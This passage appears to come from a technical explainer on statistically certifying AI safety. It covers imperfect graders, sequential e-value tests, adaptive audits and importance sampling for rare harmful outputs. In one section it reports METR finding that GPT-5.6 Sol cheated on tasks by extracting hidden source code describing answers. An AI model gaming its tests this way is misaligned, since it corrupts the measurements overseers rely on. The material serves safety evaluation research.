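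Feng and colleagues call the resulting loss of power the "oracle gap". By their formulas, a system with a true failure rate of 20 percent would pass this test about half the time. It would pass about 30 percent of the time if the team used only the 100 human labels, and almost always if the team knew the grader's error rates. The team can narrow the gap by assuming, for example, that the TPR is at least 80 percent, but if that assumption is wrong, the test may pass too many unsafe systems.

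Feng and colleagues ran simulations at the same scale as this example, with 100 human labels, 10,000 grader labels and a limit of 25 percent, repeating each 1,000 times. They also tested small AI models that classify comments as toxic or hateful, and the safety of answers from Alpaca-7B, an older language model, with other AI models as graders. The risk of false certification stayed at about 5 percent, and with a good grader the method had more power than human labels alone. It lost that advantage when the grader had a TPR of 95 percent but an FPR of 50 percent.

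A limit of 25 percent is 250 times the filter's limit, and the method works much less well for rare failures. With 1,000 human-labelled safe outcomes and an FPR of 1 percent, even a perfect filter would pass only about 5 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for a filter exactly at the limit, so the team would learn almost nothing from the result.

The guarantee also weakens when failures are rare. Feng and colleagues describe it as holding for finite samples, but their theorem limits the risk of false certification to 5 percent plus a remainder, which shrinks only as the numbers of human-labelled failures and other samples grow. If the human-labelled set contains five failures and the grader really catches 70 percent of failures, there is a 17 percent chance that it catches all five. If it does, the formula uses a TPR of 100 percent with no uncertainty, and a filter exactly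 at the limit will pass if the grader also raises no false alarms and scores enough trials. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be poor for rare failures and suggest exact binomial bounds instead.

One of the paper's examples shows how a small human-labelled set can mislead. A classifier was wrong 41 percent of the time, against a limit of 30 percent. People had labelled only 25 of its decisions. They judged 17 of these correct, but the grader wrongly flagged nine of the 17, giving an estimated false positive rate of 53 percent. This estimate shifted the limit on the flag rate to 67 percent, so the classifier passed with a flag rate of 45 percent. A careful tester could have caught the error, because a flag rate below the false positive rate implies a negative failure rate, which is impossible.

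### When people alone would do better

A team that has already paid for human labels could ignore the grader and test the system on those labels alone. Feng and colleagues prove that, with large samples, their method has more power than this only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [ L² × TPR(1 − TPR)/θ + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − θ) ] / [ θ(1 − θ) ]

The final term, θ(1 − θ), makes the condition very hard to meet when failures are rare. For a system that fails 15 percent of the time against a limit of 25 percent, a grader with a TPR of 90 percent helps if its FPR is below about 8 percent. For a filter that fails on 1 in 2,000 requests against a limit of 1 in 1,000, the FPR must be below about 1 in 4,400.

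With a false positive rate of 1 percent, the team would need people to label about 310,000 safe outcomes for the method to reach 80 percent power on the 1-in-2,000 filter. If people judged the filter's trials directly, 19,439 trials would be enough.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the grader differently. It starts with the failure rate that people found in the small set and adjusts it by how much the grader's flag rate differs between the two sets:

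estimate = human rate + λ × (flag rate in the large set − flag rate in the small set)

If the grader flags 24 percent of the small set but only 22 percent of the large one, the small set probably contained more failures than usual, so PPI lowers the estimate. The weight λ (lambda) is 1 in the original method. A later version, PPI++, sets λ to make the estimate least noisy, so λ can be close to 0 when the grader is poor.

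The grader's false positive rate (FPR) matters a great deal when failures are rare. For a filter near its limit and a grader with an FPR of 1 percent, the original prediction-powered inference (PPI) method gives an estimate with about ten times the variance of one based on human labels alone. PPI++ reduces the variance by only about 7 percent compared with human labels alone. If the FPR were 1 in 10,000, the reduction would be about 81 percent.

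In the experiments, PPI usually had more power than the method of Feng and colleagues, especially with poor graders. They defend their own method on the ground that it shows what kind of mistakes a grader makes and helps a team choose between graders. (A team that tries several graders should estimate the winner's error rates on fresh labels, since the winner may partly have been lucky.)

A more practical advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it works even when failures are more common in the human-labelled set than in the test. The team can therefore add known failures to the labelled set instead of waiting for them to turn up. A random sample of 1,000 outcomes from the filter would contain only about one failure. Lee and colleagues show that their version of the correction stays unbiased when the two sets differ in this way, while PPI can become biased. They also suggest labelling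 a pilot set of about ten outcomes of each kind, then using the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. All this assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in both sets. A team that reuses old estimates for a new model makes the same assumption, but the new model may fail in ways that the grader judges less accurately.

### Checking flags by hand

For rare failures, a more practical design has people check every flagged outcome and a random sample of the unflagged ones. Suppose a filter handles 20,000 requests and fails on 1 in 10,000. The grader flags about 202 outcomes, which a person can check in under seven hours at two minutes each. Checking them removes the false alarms, so the team no longer needs to know the FPR.

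People checking the grader should not see its verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that this biases people towards agreeing with it. Mixing flagged and unflagged outcomes also helps, because checkers who are given only flagged outcomes know the grader flagged them all.

Failures that the grader missed are harder to account for. Suppose people confirm two of the 202 flags as real failures. If the team splits its 5 percent risk of error equally between flagged and missed failures, it can claim that flagged failures occur on at most 0.036 percent of requests. To meet the 0.1 percent limit, it must then show that missed failures occur on at most 0.064 percent. People would have to check about 5,800 unflagged outcomes, which would take 24 working days, and find no failures. Without a grader, they could have certified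 this filter by judging 4,742 outcomes and finding at most one failure. A smaller sample can still reveal a very bad grader. If a sample of 300 unflagged outcomes contains no failures, the grader is probably missing failures in less than 1 percent of all unflagged outcomes.

The team can save most of this work by testing the grader on known failures. If the grader catches 90 out of 100, its TPR is at least 82 percent at the same level of confidence. Dividing 0.036 percent by 0.82 gives an upper limit of about 0.044 percent on the filter's total failure rate, so the filter passes after only about 300 human judgements. This limit holds only if the 100 known failures resemble the ones the grader might miss. Known failures may be easier to spot than the rest, because somebody has usually already noticed them.

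In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, the AI grader caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. In one batch it flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction could not account for these defects, because with no flags its estimate is zero or less whatever the TPR. A team that checked only flagged cases would have reported no defects.

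People miss failures too, and they may disagree about what counts as one. Feng and colleagues treat the human labels as correct, so their test can certify a system only relative to those labels. They leave human disagreement to future work.

### The same test with a different score

Even with a perfect grader, two runs of the same test can give different scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents attempt 500 programming tasks from the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark. They ran the whole set ten times for each of twelve combinations of model, settings and scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). The highest and lowest scores in each set of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Scores varied even when it was set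 to zero, which should in theory make the output repeatable.

One of the agents tested solved 34.4 percent of tasks on a single try, 52.9 percent in at least one of five tries, and 15.5 percent in all five. If the tasks were dangerous, 52.9 percent would be the relevant figure for a user who can keep trying.

Newer models also give varying results across repeated runs. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 planning and optimisation tasks three times under identical conditions. It solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 all three times. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared agent configurations on four tasks and attributed about 54 percent of the variation in scores to differences between runs of the same configuration.

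Repeating a test averages out this kind of noise but not the effect of the set-up. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of tasks with one scaffold and 34.9 percent with another. DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4 percent at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at zero. A safety test at temperature zero may therefore give the wrong failure rate for a product that runs at a higher temperature.

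The computing resources available to an agent can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, with six allowances of memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no cap than with the strictest one. Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended level mainly reduced crashes. Beyond that, the model could solve tasks in ways that had been impossible, such as by installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, a fivefold increase in memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

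A crashed trial in a safety test produces no harmful output, so a simple grader may count it as safe. With strict caps, 5.8 percent of Anthropic's trials ended in infrastructure errors. If the same share of the filter's 2,995 trials crashed, only about 2,821 real trials would remain, too few to support the claim. Time limits can do more damage if harmful behaviour takes longer than safe behaviour, because they cut off the trials that would have shown harm. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to recalibrate time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

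Anthropic staff also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though they did not measure the effect. Trials run in one session may all be affected in the same way, which would make their results correlated, like those from paraphrases of one request. Anthropic recommends running a test at several times of day and on several days.

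The tools available to an agent can change scores by different amounts for different models. Cursor, a company that sells an AI programming tool, reran two coding benchmarks after blocking most internet access and hiding the projects' histories, where agents could find the answers. On one benchmark, this changed Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than 1 point and Opus 4.8 Max's by 9.1 points. A comparison between those two models would therefore depend heavily on the set-up.

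These measurements come from ability tests where success is fairly common, so the effect sizes do not carry over directly to rare safety failures. But an effect of even a tenth of a point would be as large as the filter's whole limit.

### How to count cheating

The rule for scoring a trial can matter more than any of this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's test has 228 tasks, mostly related to software engineering, each with an automated scorer. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), engineers typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones.

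GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three scoring rules.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
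| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Changing the scoring rule multiplies the estimate by more than 23, and both alternative estimates lie outside the confidence interval for the usual rule. That interval accounts only for sampling error under the usual rule, not for the choice of rule. Leaving out the cheating attempts does not solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

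METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. None of the three scoring rules is clearly the cautious one. Counting cheating as failure makes the model look less capable and so less dangerous, but a model that cheats on a task may also be able to solve it honestly. METR also says that the prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the set-up and the scoring rule can both change the result.

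The filter's test could depend on its scoring rule in the same way. Suppose the team runs the version with 19,439 requests, which allows twelve failures, and the graders agree that ten requests were failures. On another five, the filter cut off the model's answer partway through, and the graders disagree about whether the useful part had already been sent. The filter passes if the team counts those five as safe and fails if it counts them as failures, so the team needs to choose the rule before it sees the results.

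## Tests that can stop early or change course

The sample sizes so far assume that the team fixes the number of trials before it starts. But a team with ten working days will watch the results as they come in, and may want to stop early if the filter looks good, continue after a failure, or switch to requests that seem to cause trouble. The standard formulas don't allow for these changes, but other methods do.

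### Why extra looks raise the risk

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the starting hypothesis is true. For the filter, it is the probability that a filter exactly at the limit would fail no more often than this one did. A team that accepts the filter when the p-value is at most 0.05 runs a 5 percent risk of false certification, provided it checks the results only once, after a number of trials chosen in advance.

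Each extra look at the results gives an unsafe filter another chance to pass by luck. In the earlier table of test sizes, continuing from the first row to the second raised the risk to 7.6 percent. A team that worked down all six rows and stopped at the first one the filter satisfied would certify a filter exactly at the limit about 15 percent of the time. If the team kept testing and checking the results forever, it would eventually certify any such filter.

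Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 studies of a reading app that had no effect. Each study compared two groups of pupils, checked the results after every 10 pupils per group, and stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05. By 100 pupils per group, 19.5 percent of the studies had falsely found a benefit. By 1,000 per group, after 100 checks, 37.6 percent had. Testing only once, at 1,000 per group, gave a false positive 5.1 percent of the time.

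The same error can occur when software, rather than a person, decides when to stop. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) studies systems that generate an answer, score it with a verifier, and try again until the score is good enough to release. The paper proves that releasing an answer as soon as a step's p-value falls below a fixed threshold does not control the risk of releasing a bad one.

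A team that plans when it will check its results can set a stricter threshold for each check, as clinical trials often do. In one common design, a trial stops halfway if the p-value is below about 0.005, and otherwise uses a threshold of about 0.048 at the end. This keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5 percent, but the guarantee covers only the planned checks.

### A running score for the filter

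Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that needs no fixed number of trials. Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* compares two specific failure rates and updates a likelihood ratio after every trial. Suppose the team compares an unsafe rate of 0.1 percent with a safe rate of 0.01 percent. Here it is convenient to put the safe rate on top, so that a high score favours safety. The score starts at 1. After a clean trial, the team multiplies it by

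0.9999 / 0.999 = 1.0009

and after a failure by

0.0001 / 0.001 = 0.1

The team certifies the filter if the score reaches 20. With no failures, this takes ln 20 / ln(0.9999/0.999), or 3,327 trials. Each failure divides the score by 10, and the team needs about 2,557 more failure-free trials to recover.

For each number of failures, the table shows when the filter passes and what share of filters would have passed by then.

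| Failures so far | Trials needed to pass | Share passed by then, if the filter fails 1 in 10,000 | Share passed by then, if the filter is exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,327 | 72% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 5,885 | 90% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 8,443 | 96% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 11,001 | 98% | 4.9% |

The last column never rises above 5 percent, however long the team continues. The fixed test needed only 2,995 clean trials, but an unsafe filter already had a 5 percent chance of passing that many without a failure, so a single failure had to end the test. Requiring 332 more clean trials lowers that chance to 3.6 percent, which leaves 1.4 percentage points for the chance that an unsafe filter passes later, after one or more failures.

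This flexibility makes the test less likely to certify a good filter within a set number of trials. If the team knows that it will run exactly 4,742 trials, a fixed test that allows one failure certifies 92 percent of the 1-in-10,000 filters, while Wald's running score certifies only 72 percent of them by then. But most good filters finish early with the running score. It needs about 4,470 trials on average to certify a 1-in-10,000 filter, and it eventually certifies all of them, while a fixed test with 99 percent power always needs 7,752 trials. The saving is similar to the reduction of up to 40 percent that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for their tests of dangerous capabilities.

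Wald's full test also has a lower boundary, at which the team stops the test and rejects the filter. If the team set this boundary at 0.2, any failure in the first 770 trials would end the test. A lower boundary saves time on bad filters and cannot raise the risk of false certification, but it rejects some good filters that happen to fail early.

### Betting on the next request

The *e-process* is the modern successor to Wald's score. An *e-value* is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the starting hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running score that meets the same conditions no matter when the tester stops. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, note that statisticians have used such quantities for most of a century, although both names are only about five years old.

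The filter's score is an e-process. At a failure rate of exactly 0.1 percent, the average factor for one trial is

0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 1.0009009 = 1

A worse filter fails more often, so the average factor is below 1. The guarantee therefore covers every unsafe filter, even though the calculation uses only one unsafe rate.

Wald's score changes by the same factors as the money of a gambler who starts with £1. Before each request, the gambler stakes 90 percent of the money on the filter handling it safely. The bookmaker sets odds that would be fair for a filter exactly at the limit, so a winning bet earns 1/999 of the stake. A clean trial therefore increases the gambler's money by 0.09 percent, and a failure leaves a tenth of it.

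Suppose 1,000 bettors each start with £1, make fair bets on filters that are exactly at the limit, and stop if they reach £20. On average they still have £1,000 between them, so on average no more than 50 can have reached £20. This is an example of *Ville's inequality*. If the bettors' average wealth never exceeds £1, a given bettor's chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. Since the bound covers the whole run, it doesn't matter when the team looks or why it stops.

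The fixed test is the special case in which the bettor stakes everything on every trial. The money then reaches £20 after 2,995 clean trials, but one failure bankrupts the bettor. Holding back 10 percent slows the growth slightly but lets the bettor recover from a failure.

The right stake depends on how often the filter is likely to fail. A filter that fails on 1 in 2,000 requests meets the criterion, but a bettor who stakes 90 percent on it will reach £20 only about half the time, even with unlimited trials, because each failure loses too much money. Staking 50 percent would eventually certify every such filter. Making up for a failure would then take only 1,385 more clean trials, but a test with no failures would take 5,987 trials, and the average test about 19,500. A poor choice of stake wastes trials, but any of these stakes keeps the risk of false certification at or below 5 percent.

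### How much of the 5 percent the test uses

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) checked the guarantee on a certificate for AI agents by simulating 8,000 sequences of 500 missions each. The simulated success rate was 80 percent, exactly on the boundary that the certificate tests. The researchers tried six betting stakes across the allowed range. With the worst stake, 4.71 percent of sequences falsely earned a certificate at some point.

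The real error rate can be well below 5 percent. In Patra and Jha's simulation, e-processes gave false positives in about 2 percent of the studies. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives three causes for such gaps: the score may jump well past 20 instead of just reaching it, the mechanism may be worse than the limit, and some runs may end before the score has had time to reach 20. For a filter exactly at the limit, only the last cause matters much, because the score rises by just 0.09 percent at a time.

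A test that leaves part of its error allowance unused has less power. When the reading app had a small benefit, Patra and Jha found that their e-processes detected it in 17 to 21 percent of studies by 200 pupils per group, depending on how they set the bets. A fixed test planned for that size would have detected it 52 percent of the time. By 1,000 pupils per group, the e-processes had detected it in 89 to 95 percent of studies. A team that has time for only a few hundred trials and doesn't intend to stop early is therefore better off with a fixed test.

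### Changing the plan partway through

An e-process can also continue after an interruption. If the ten days end with the filter's score at 12, another team can continue from that score and certify the filter after 568 more clean trials. A fixed test that ends just short of its target can't be extended this way unless the team accounts for the extra look at the data.

The team can also change its stake. After 1,540 clean trials, the filter's score is about 4, and at the current stake it would need 1,787 more clean trials to reach 20. If time is short, the team can stake the whole score on every later trial and reduce that number to 1,609, but a single failure would then reduce the score to zero for good.

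Brannath and Fischer (2026) show in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that this is equivalent to a method long used in clinical trials. Adaptive trials let researchers redesign the second stage after seeing the results of the first, as long as the second stage stays within the remaining error allowance. A score of 4 corresponds to an allowance of 4 × 5 percent, or 20 percent. The team can therefore replace the rest of the filter's test with any other valid test whose risk of false certification is at most 20 percent. Adaptive trials usually aim to use the whole 5 percent, while e-processes leave room to continue testing.

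The team must choose each bet before it sees the outcome. It can't run ten scores with different stakes and report the highest, but it can average them using weights chosen in advance. It also can't drop a failed run and start again at 1 with the same filter, because that would give the filter a second 5 percent chance.

An e-process relies on the same assumptions about the trials as a fixed test. If many of the requests are paraphrases of one another, the odds on a request much like one the filter has just blocked are too generous, and the bettor can make money even if the filter is unsafe. Missed failures have a similar effect. If a grader catches only 90 percent of failures, a filter at the 0.1 percent limit appears to fail on only 0.09 percent of requests, so the team would have to base the odds on 0.09 percent.

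Passing also doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep behaving well. In another check, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* simulated an agent that crossed the certification threshold at mission 14 and later failed 340 times in a row, which erased nearly all of the score. A team that had stopped testing at mission 14 would have seen none of those failures, so monitoring after release is needed to detect such a change.

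When judging outcomes takes a lot of work, a team may want to choose which ones to judge as it goes along. *CELEUS* (2026) combines easily obtained predictions of a language model's scores with a smaller number of real judgements, requested during the evaluation. It uses e-processes to keep the confidence interval valid as these judgements arrive. The aim is still to estimate a rate for a stated population, whereas many testers choose cases to find the system's weak points.

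### Audits that hunt for weak points

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, by Siyu Zhou, Patrick Vossler and colleagues, deals with auditors who choose each test case based on earlier results. Testers often do this with as few as 10 to 50 cases. The paper tests two hypotheses side by side: that the model has no *failure mode*, and that the auditor will find one.

To count as a failure mode, a group of inputs must make up at least a stated share of all inputs (5 percent in the experiments), and the model's average score on that group must be below a limit. The auditor must identify such groups within a fixed number of observations.

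Each hypothesis has its own e-process, or running score. The model's score rises when the system does badly on the cases the auditor picks, and reaching 20 shows that a failure mode exists. The auditor's score rises when the system does well on those cases, and reaching 20 means the system has passed this audit.

The auditor can find a failure mode at any time, but can't pass the system before using up the budget. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better. While any budget remains, the auditor might still be about to find a failure mode, so any test with a real chance of passing a good system early would pass a bad one just as often.

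Passing the audit implies general robustness only if the auditor's choices eventually converge on groups that score below the limit whenever a failure mode exists. If this condition holds, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, so rejecting the auditor's hypothesis amounts to accepting the model's. Zhou and colleagues suggest several strategies that can meet it, including random sampling combined with a statistical model that learns where the system does badly. But the result describes what happens as the budget grows without limit, and doesn't give the probability that a particular auditor will miss a failure mode in 250 observations.

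### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a model's answers to 448 difficult science questions. In most versions the model was weak at chemistry, and the limit was 85 percent accuracy. They compared auditors with fixed sampling plans to an adaptive auditor, which retrained a small set of neural networks after every answer to predict where the model would fail. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, and they repeated each version 100 times.

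The adaptive auditor found the weakness far more often than the fixed plans did. An auditor given the location of the weakness could demonstrate it with as few as 15 to 25 questions. When the model had no failure mode, none of the methods reported one.

The fixed plans often passed a model that did have a failure mode. Those passes were statistically correct, because the auditor was not going to find the problem and so its hypothesis was false. But the passes were not evidence that the model was robust, and Zhou and colleagues warn against reading them that way. Sound models took longer to pass with better auditors, because those auditors kept finding the hardest questions.

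The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from hospital notes. Its output agreed with human annotations 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement in the 28 categories ranged from 58 to 100 percent. Eleven categories fell below the limit of 83 percent. The adaptive auditor was not given each category's accuracy, but it shifted its sampling toward the less accurate ones. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

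### Why 20 cases can be enough

The science questions had to be answered with at least 85 percent accuracy, so the allowed failure rate was 15 percent. If a group of questions has twice that failure rate, each wrong answer doubles the score and each right answer multiplies it by 0.82. The score then reaches 20 after about 42 questions on average. A group with a higher failure rate takes fewer questions. In the experiment with the largest weakness, the model got at least 60 percent of chemistry questions wrong.

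By the same calculation, testing the filter against a limit of 0.1 percent takes about 7,700 requests if the true rate is 0.2 percent. Almost all of them are clean and provide very little information. Clearing a system also takes many more results when the limit is lower. At 95 percent confidence, 19 clean results are enough to show that a failure rate is below 15 percent, but showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

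Targeted testing can still expose rare failures quickly if they are concentrated in one kind of request. Suppose requests in one obscure cipher make up 0.2 percent of harmful requests, and the filter lets all of them through. A random test would need 500 requests on average to find the first failure, but an auditor who suspects the cipher needs only one.

However, an auditor who doesn't think of the cipher may find nothing, and the definition of a failure mode would not cover it anyway. Even in the worst group containing 5 percent of requests, the cipher would cause a failure rate of only 4 percent, well within the allowance of 15 percent. A filter could therefore miss the safety criterion by a factor of two and still have no failure mode. To make the audit relevant to the filter, the team would need both a much stricter limit and a much smaller minimum group size, which would remove most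 of the advantage of a small test.

Finding a failure is therefore much stronger evidence than finding nothing. Kaur makes this point about whether a rare harmful capability exists. If a procedure has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a harmful output that testers can reproduce favours the capability's existence by 100 to 1. A search that finds nothing leaves the odds almost unchanged, because testers would probably have missed rare failures anyway.

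If no collection of real inputs exists, the auditor has to write test cases or generate them with an AI model. A pass then applies only to the kinds of cases the auditor can produce, and a failure mode found this way may be too rare in real use to meet the definition.

For the same reason, the raw results of an adaptive audit do not estimate an average failure rate. The auditor of the hospital notes deliberately oversampled the worst categories, so its raw results would make the system look less accurate than it is. To recover the average, a tester has to know how much more or less often each kind of case appears in the test than in real use. Methods for estimating very rare failures keep track of these differences.

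## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

Rarer failures take more trials to measure by counting. A team needs roughly 16/p trials to estimate a failure rate p with a standard error of a quarter of p. That is 16,000 trials for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 1.6 million for a rate of 1 in 100,000. Testers of AI models have recently borrowed methods that engineers developed to estimate such rates with far fewer trials. Each method saves trials by adding an assumption, and if that assumption is wrong, the estimate can look precise but be badly wrong.

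### Testing the dangerous cases more often

*Importance sampling* tests dangerous cases more often than they occur, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose again that requests in an obscure cipher make up 0.2 percent of harmful requests. This time the filter lets 20 percent of them through and blocks everything else, so its true failure rate is 0.04 percent, or 1 in 2,500. A test of 1,000 random harmful requests would find no failures 67 percent of the time.

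The team instead writes half of its 1,000 requests in the cipher. Each trial then gets a weight:

weight = share of such cases in real use / share of such cases in the test

For a cipher request, this is 0.002/0.5, or 0.004, so each failure counts as 0.004 of a failure. About 100 of the 500 cipher requests cause failures. Together they count as 0.4 failures in 1,000 requests, which gives the correct rate of 0.04 percent. The standard error is about a tenth of the estimate, and a random test would need about 278,000 requests to be as precise.

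The ordinary requests in the other half have a weight of about 2, so one failure there counts as much as 500 cipher failures. Suppose the filter also lets through 1 in 2,500 ordinary requests, which doubles its true failure rate to 0.08 percent. There is an 82 percent chance that none of the 500 ordinary requests will fail, in which case the team will report half the true rate with a misleadingly small standard error. If one does fail, the estimate jumps to about 0.24 percent, three times the true rate. The estimates are still right on average over many tests, but hardly any single test comes close to the true rate.

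### Sampling from a less safe version of a model

Testers can reweight a model's responses in the same way. A model that answers the same request differently each time has a separate failure rate for each request, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate that rate by sampling from an altered version of the model that gives harmful responses more often. For each response x, they calculate its probability under the original model, p(x), and under the altered one, q(x). If h(x) is 1 when a grader judges the response harmful and 0 otherwise, then k responses give

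estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

If the altered model is 200 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful response, testers count that response as 1/200 of a failure. They can calculate each model's probability of giving the response by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token (a word or part of a word). Angell and colleagues made the altered versions by shifting a model's internal activity while it was generating text, without retraining it.

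They first measured how much an ordinary test misses. They gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, to five small open models, without trying to trick the models into answering. In one run, they recorded the single response each model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. In another, they sampled 10,000 responses to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 responses |
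|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues then checked whether importance sampling could estimate the failure rates with fewer samples. For most requests, 1,000 responses from the altered model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, with the largest reduction where failures were rarest. It could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, tested with 20 harmless but leading questions each.

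The check is weakest at the lowest rates, because the direct estimates are poor there. At 95 percent confidence, a single failure in 10,000 responses is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. The agreement at rates near 1 in 1,000 is better evidence, because 10,000 responses then contain about ten failures.

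The method also showed how much a failure rate depends on wording. Angell and colleagues had another AI model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and the estimated rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rephrasing. The first figure is unreliable, because the altered model may have produced only harmful responses that the original would almost never give and missed the ones it would be more likely to give.

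A direct check gave more support to the high estimates. In that check, which used 100 requests and 100 responses to each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the original requests and to 61 percent of their worst rephrasings.

This method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an outside team usually can't run it on a commercial model without the developer's help.

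### When the altered version fails differently

The weights in importance sampling become unstable when responses are long, because each weight is the product of the probability ratios for every token. If the original model is 5 percent more likely than the altered one to choose each of 100 tokens, the weight is about 131, compared with about 0.006 if it is 5 percent less likely each time. A few heavily weighted responses can then determine the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce the problem by blending the altered model with the original, so that the token probabilities differ less.

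Failures that the altered version never produces are harder to deal with. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely the failures of altered models resemble real ones. The researchers sampled a billion short responses from a small model, 50 million for each of 20 ordinary prompts. They used a program to search the responses for simple behaviours such as swearing, switching to Chinese or mentioning goblins. They then built 21 tasks in which the behaviour's rate ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and compared the real examples with those from various altered versions.

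None of the methods was both efficient and faithful to the original model's behaviour. In one task, the model had to explain the phrase "get sandbagged", and the test looked for swearing. In a real example, the model gave a more or less ordinary explanation that included a swear word. A version altered with Angell and colleagues' method produced a nearly unreadable string of word fragments with a swear word among them. Measuring only how often the model produces such strings gives very little information about the swearing that users would see.

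Xun and colleagues measure the mismatch with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. As a rough rule, importance sampling needs about e^D failures from the altered version, where D is the divergence of the real failures from the altered ones. In the "sandbagged" task, D was 3.1 for a version trained on real examples, or about 22 failures. For a version that relied on a specially chosen instruction, D was 25.1, or about 80 billion failures. For the version that produced the garbled string, D reached 50, the top of the scale.

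Training on real examples worked best, but in this task it took 3.7 million model runs, many of them just to find the examples. A method that first has to find thousands or millions of ordinary responses saves little computation.

These results are consistent with those of Angell and colleagues, who also blend with the original model. Xun and colleagues found that blending lowered the divergence for every method they tried it on. They also found that the success of the type of alteration Angell and colleagues use depended more on the behaviour than on its rarity, so it may suit harmful answers better than swearing. But a good match for one behaviour isn't evidence of a good match for another. Divergences were also high when Xun and colleagues tried the methods that need less compute on models more than 30 times larger, and every method did worse on longer responses.

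Testers of automated vehicles have the same problem. Kalra and Paddock's hundreds of millions of miles are too many to drive, so testers use *accelerated evaluation*, which simulates traffic, makes dangerous situations more common, and reweights the results to correct for this. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that the method can produce an estimate that is far too low while its calculated error looks acceptable.

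Their proof uses a failure that can happen in two ways. Suppose a simulated car crashes if another driver's speed is more than 4 standard deviations above average or more than 3.6 below it. If speeds follow a normal distribution, the true crash rate is about 19 in 100,000. Testers who know only about the crashes with fast drivers might simulate speeds centred on 4 standard deviations above average. They will see plenty of crashes and get a stable estimate of about 3 in 100,000, which leaves out the crashes with slow drivers because their simulation almost never produces a very slow driver. The estimate is about six times too low, and running more simulations would only make the testers more confident in it.

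Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper limit on the crash rate instead. Their method trains a classifier to draw a boundary around all the conditions that cause crashes, erring on the side of including safe ones, and then estimates how often traffic conditions fall inside it. If the classifier is poor, the limit is too high but still valid. The limit is guaranteed to hold only if making conditions more extreme never turns a crash into a safe outcome. That is plausible for braking distances, but it is hard to say what "more extreme" would mean for the wording of a request.

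A simpler precaution is to draw a tenth of the sample from the unaltered system. No weight can then exceed 10, and every kind of failure has some chance of appearing. Failures that the altered system does not produce will still appear only in that tenth, at their natural rate. If none appear, this is no stronger evidence that they are rare than an ordinary test a tenth of the size with no failures.

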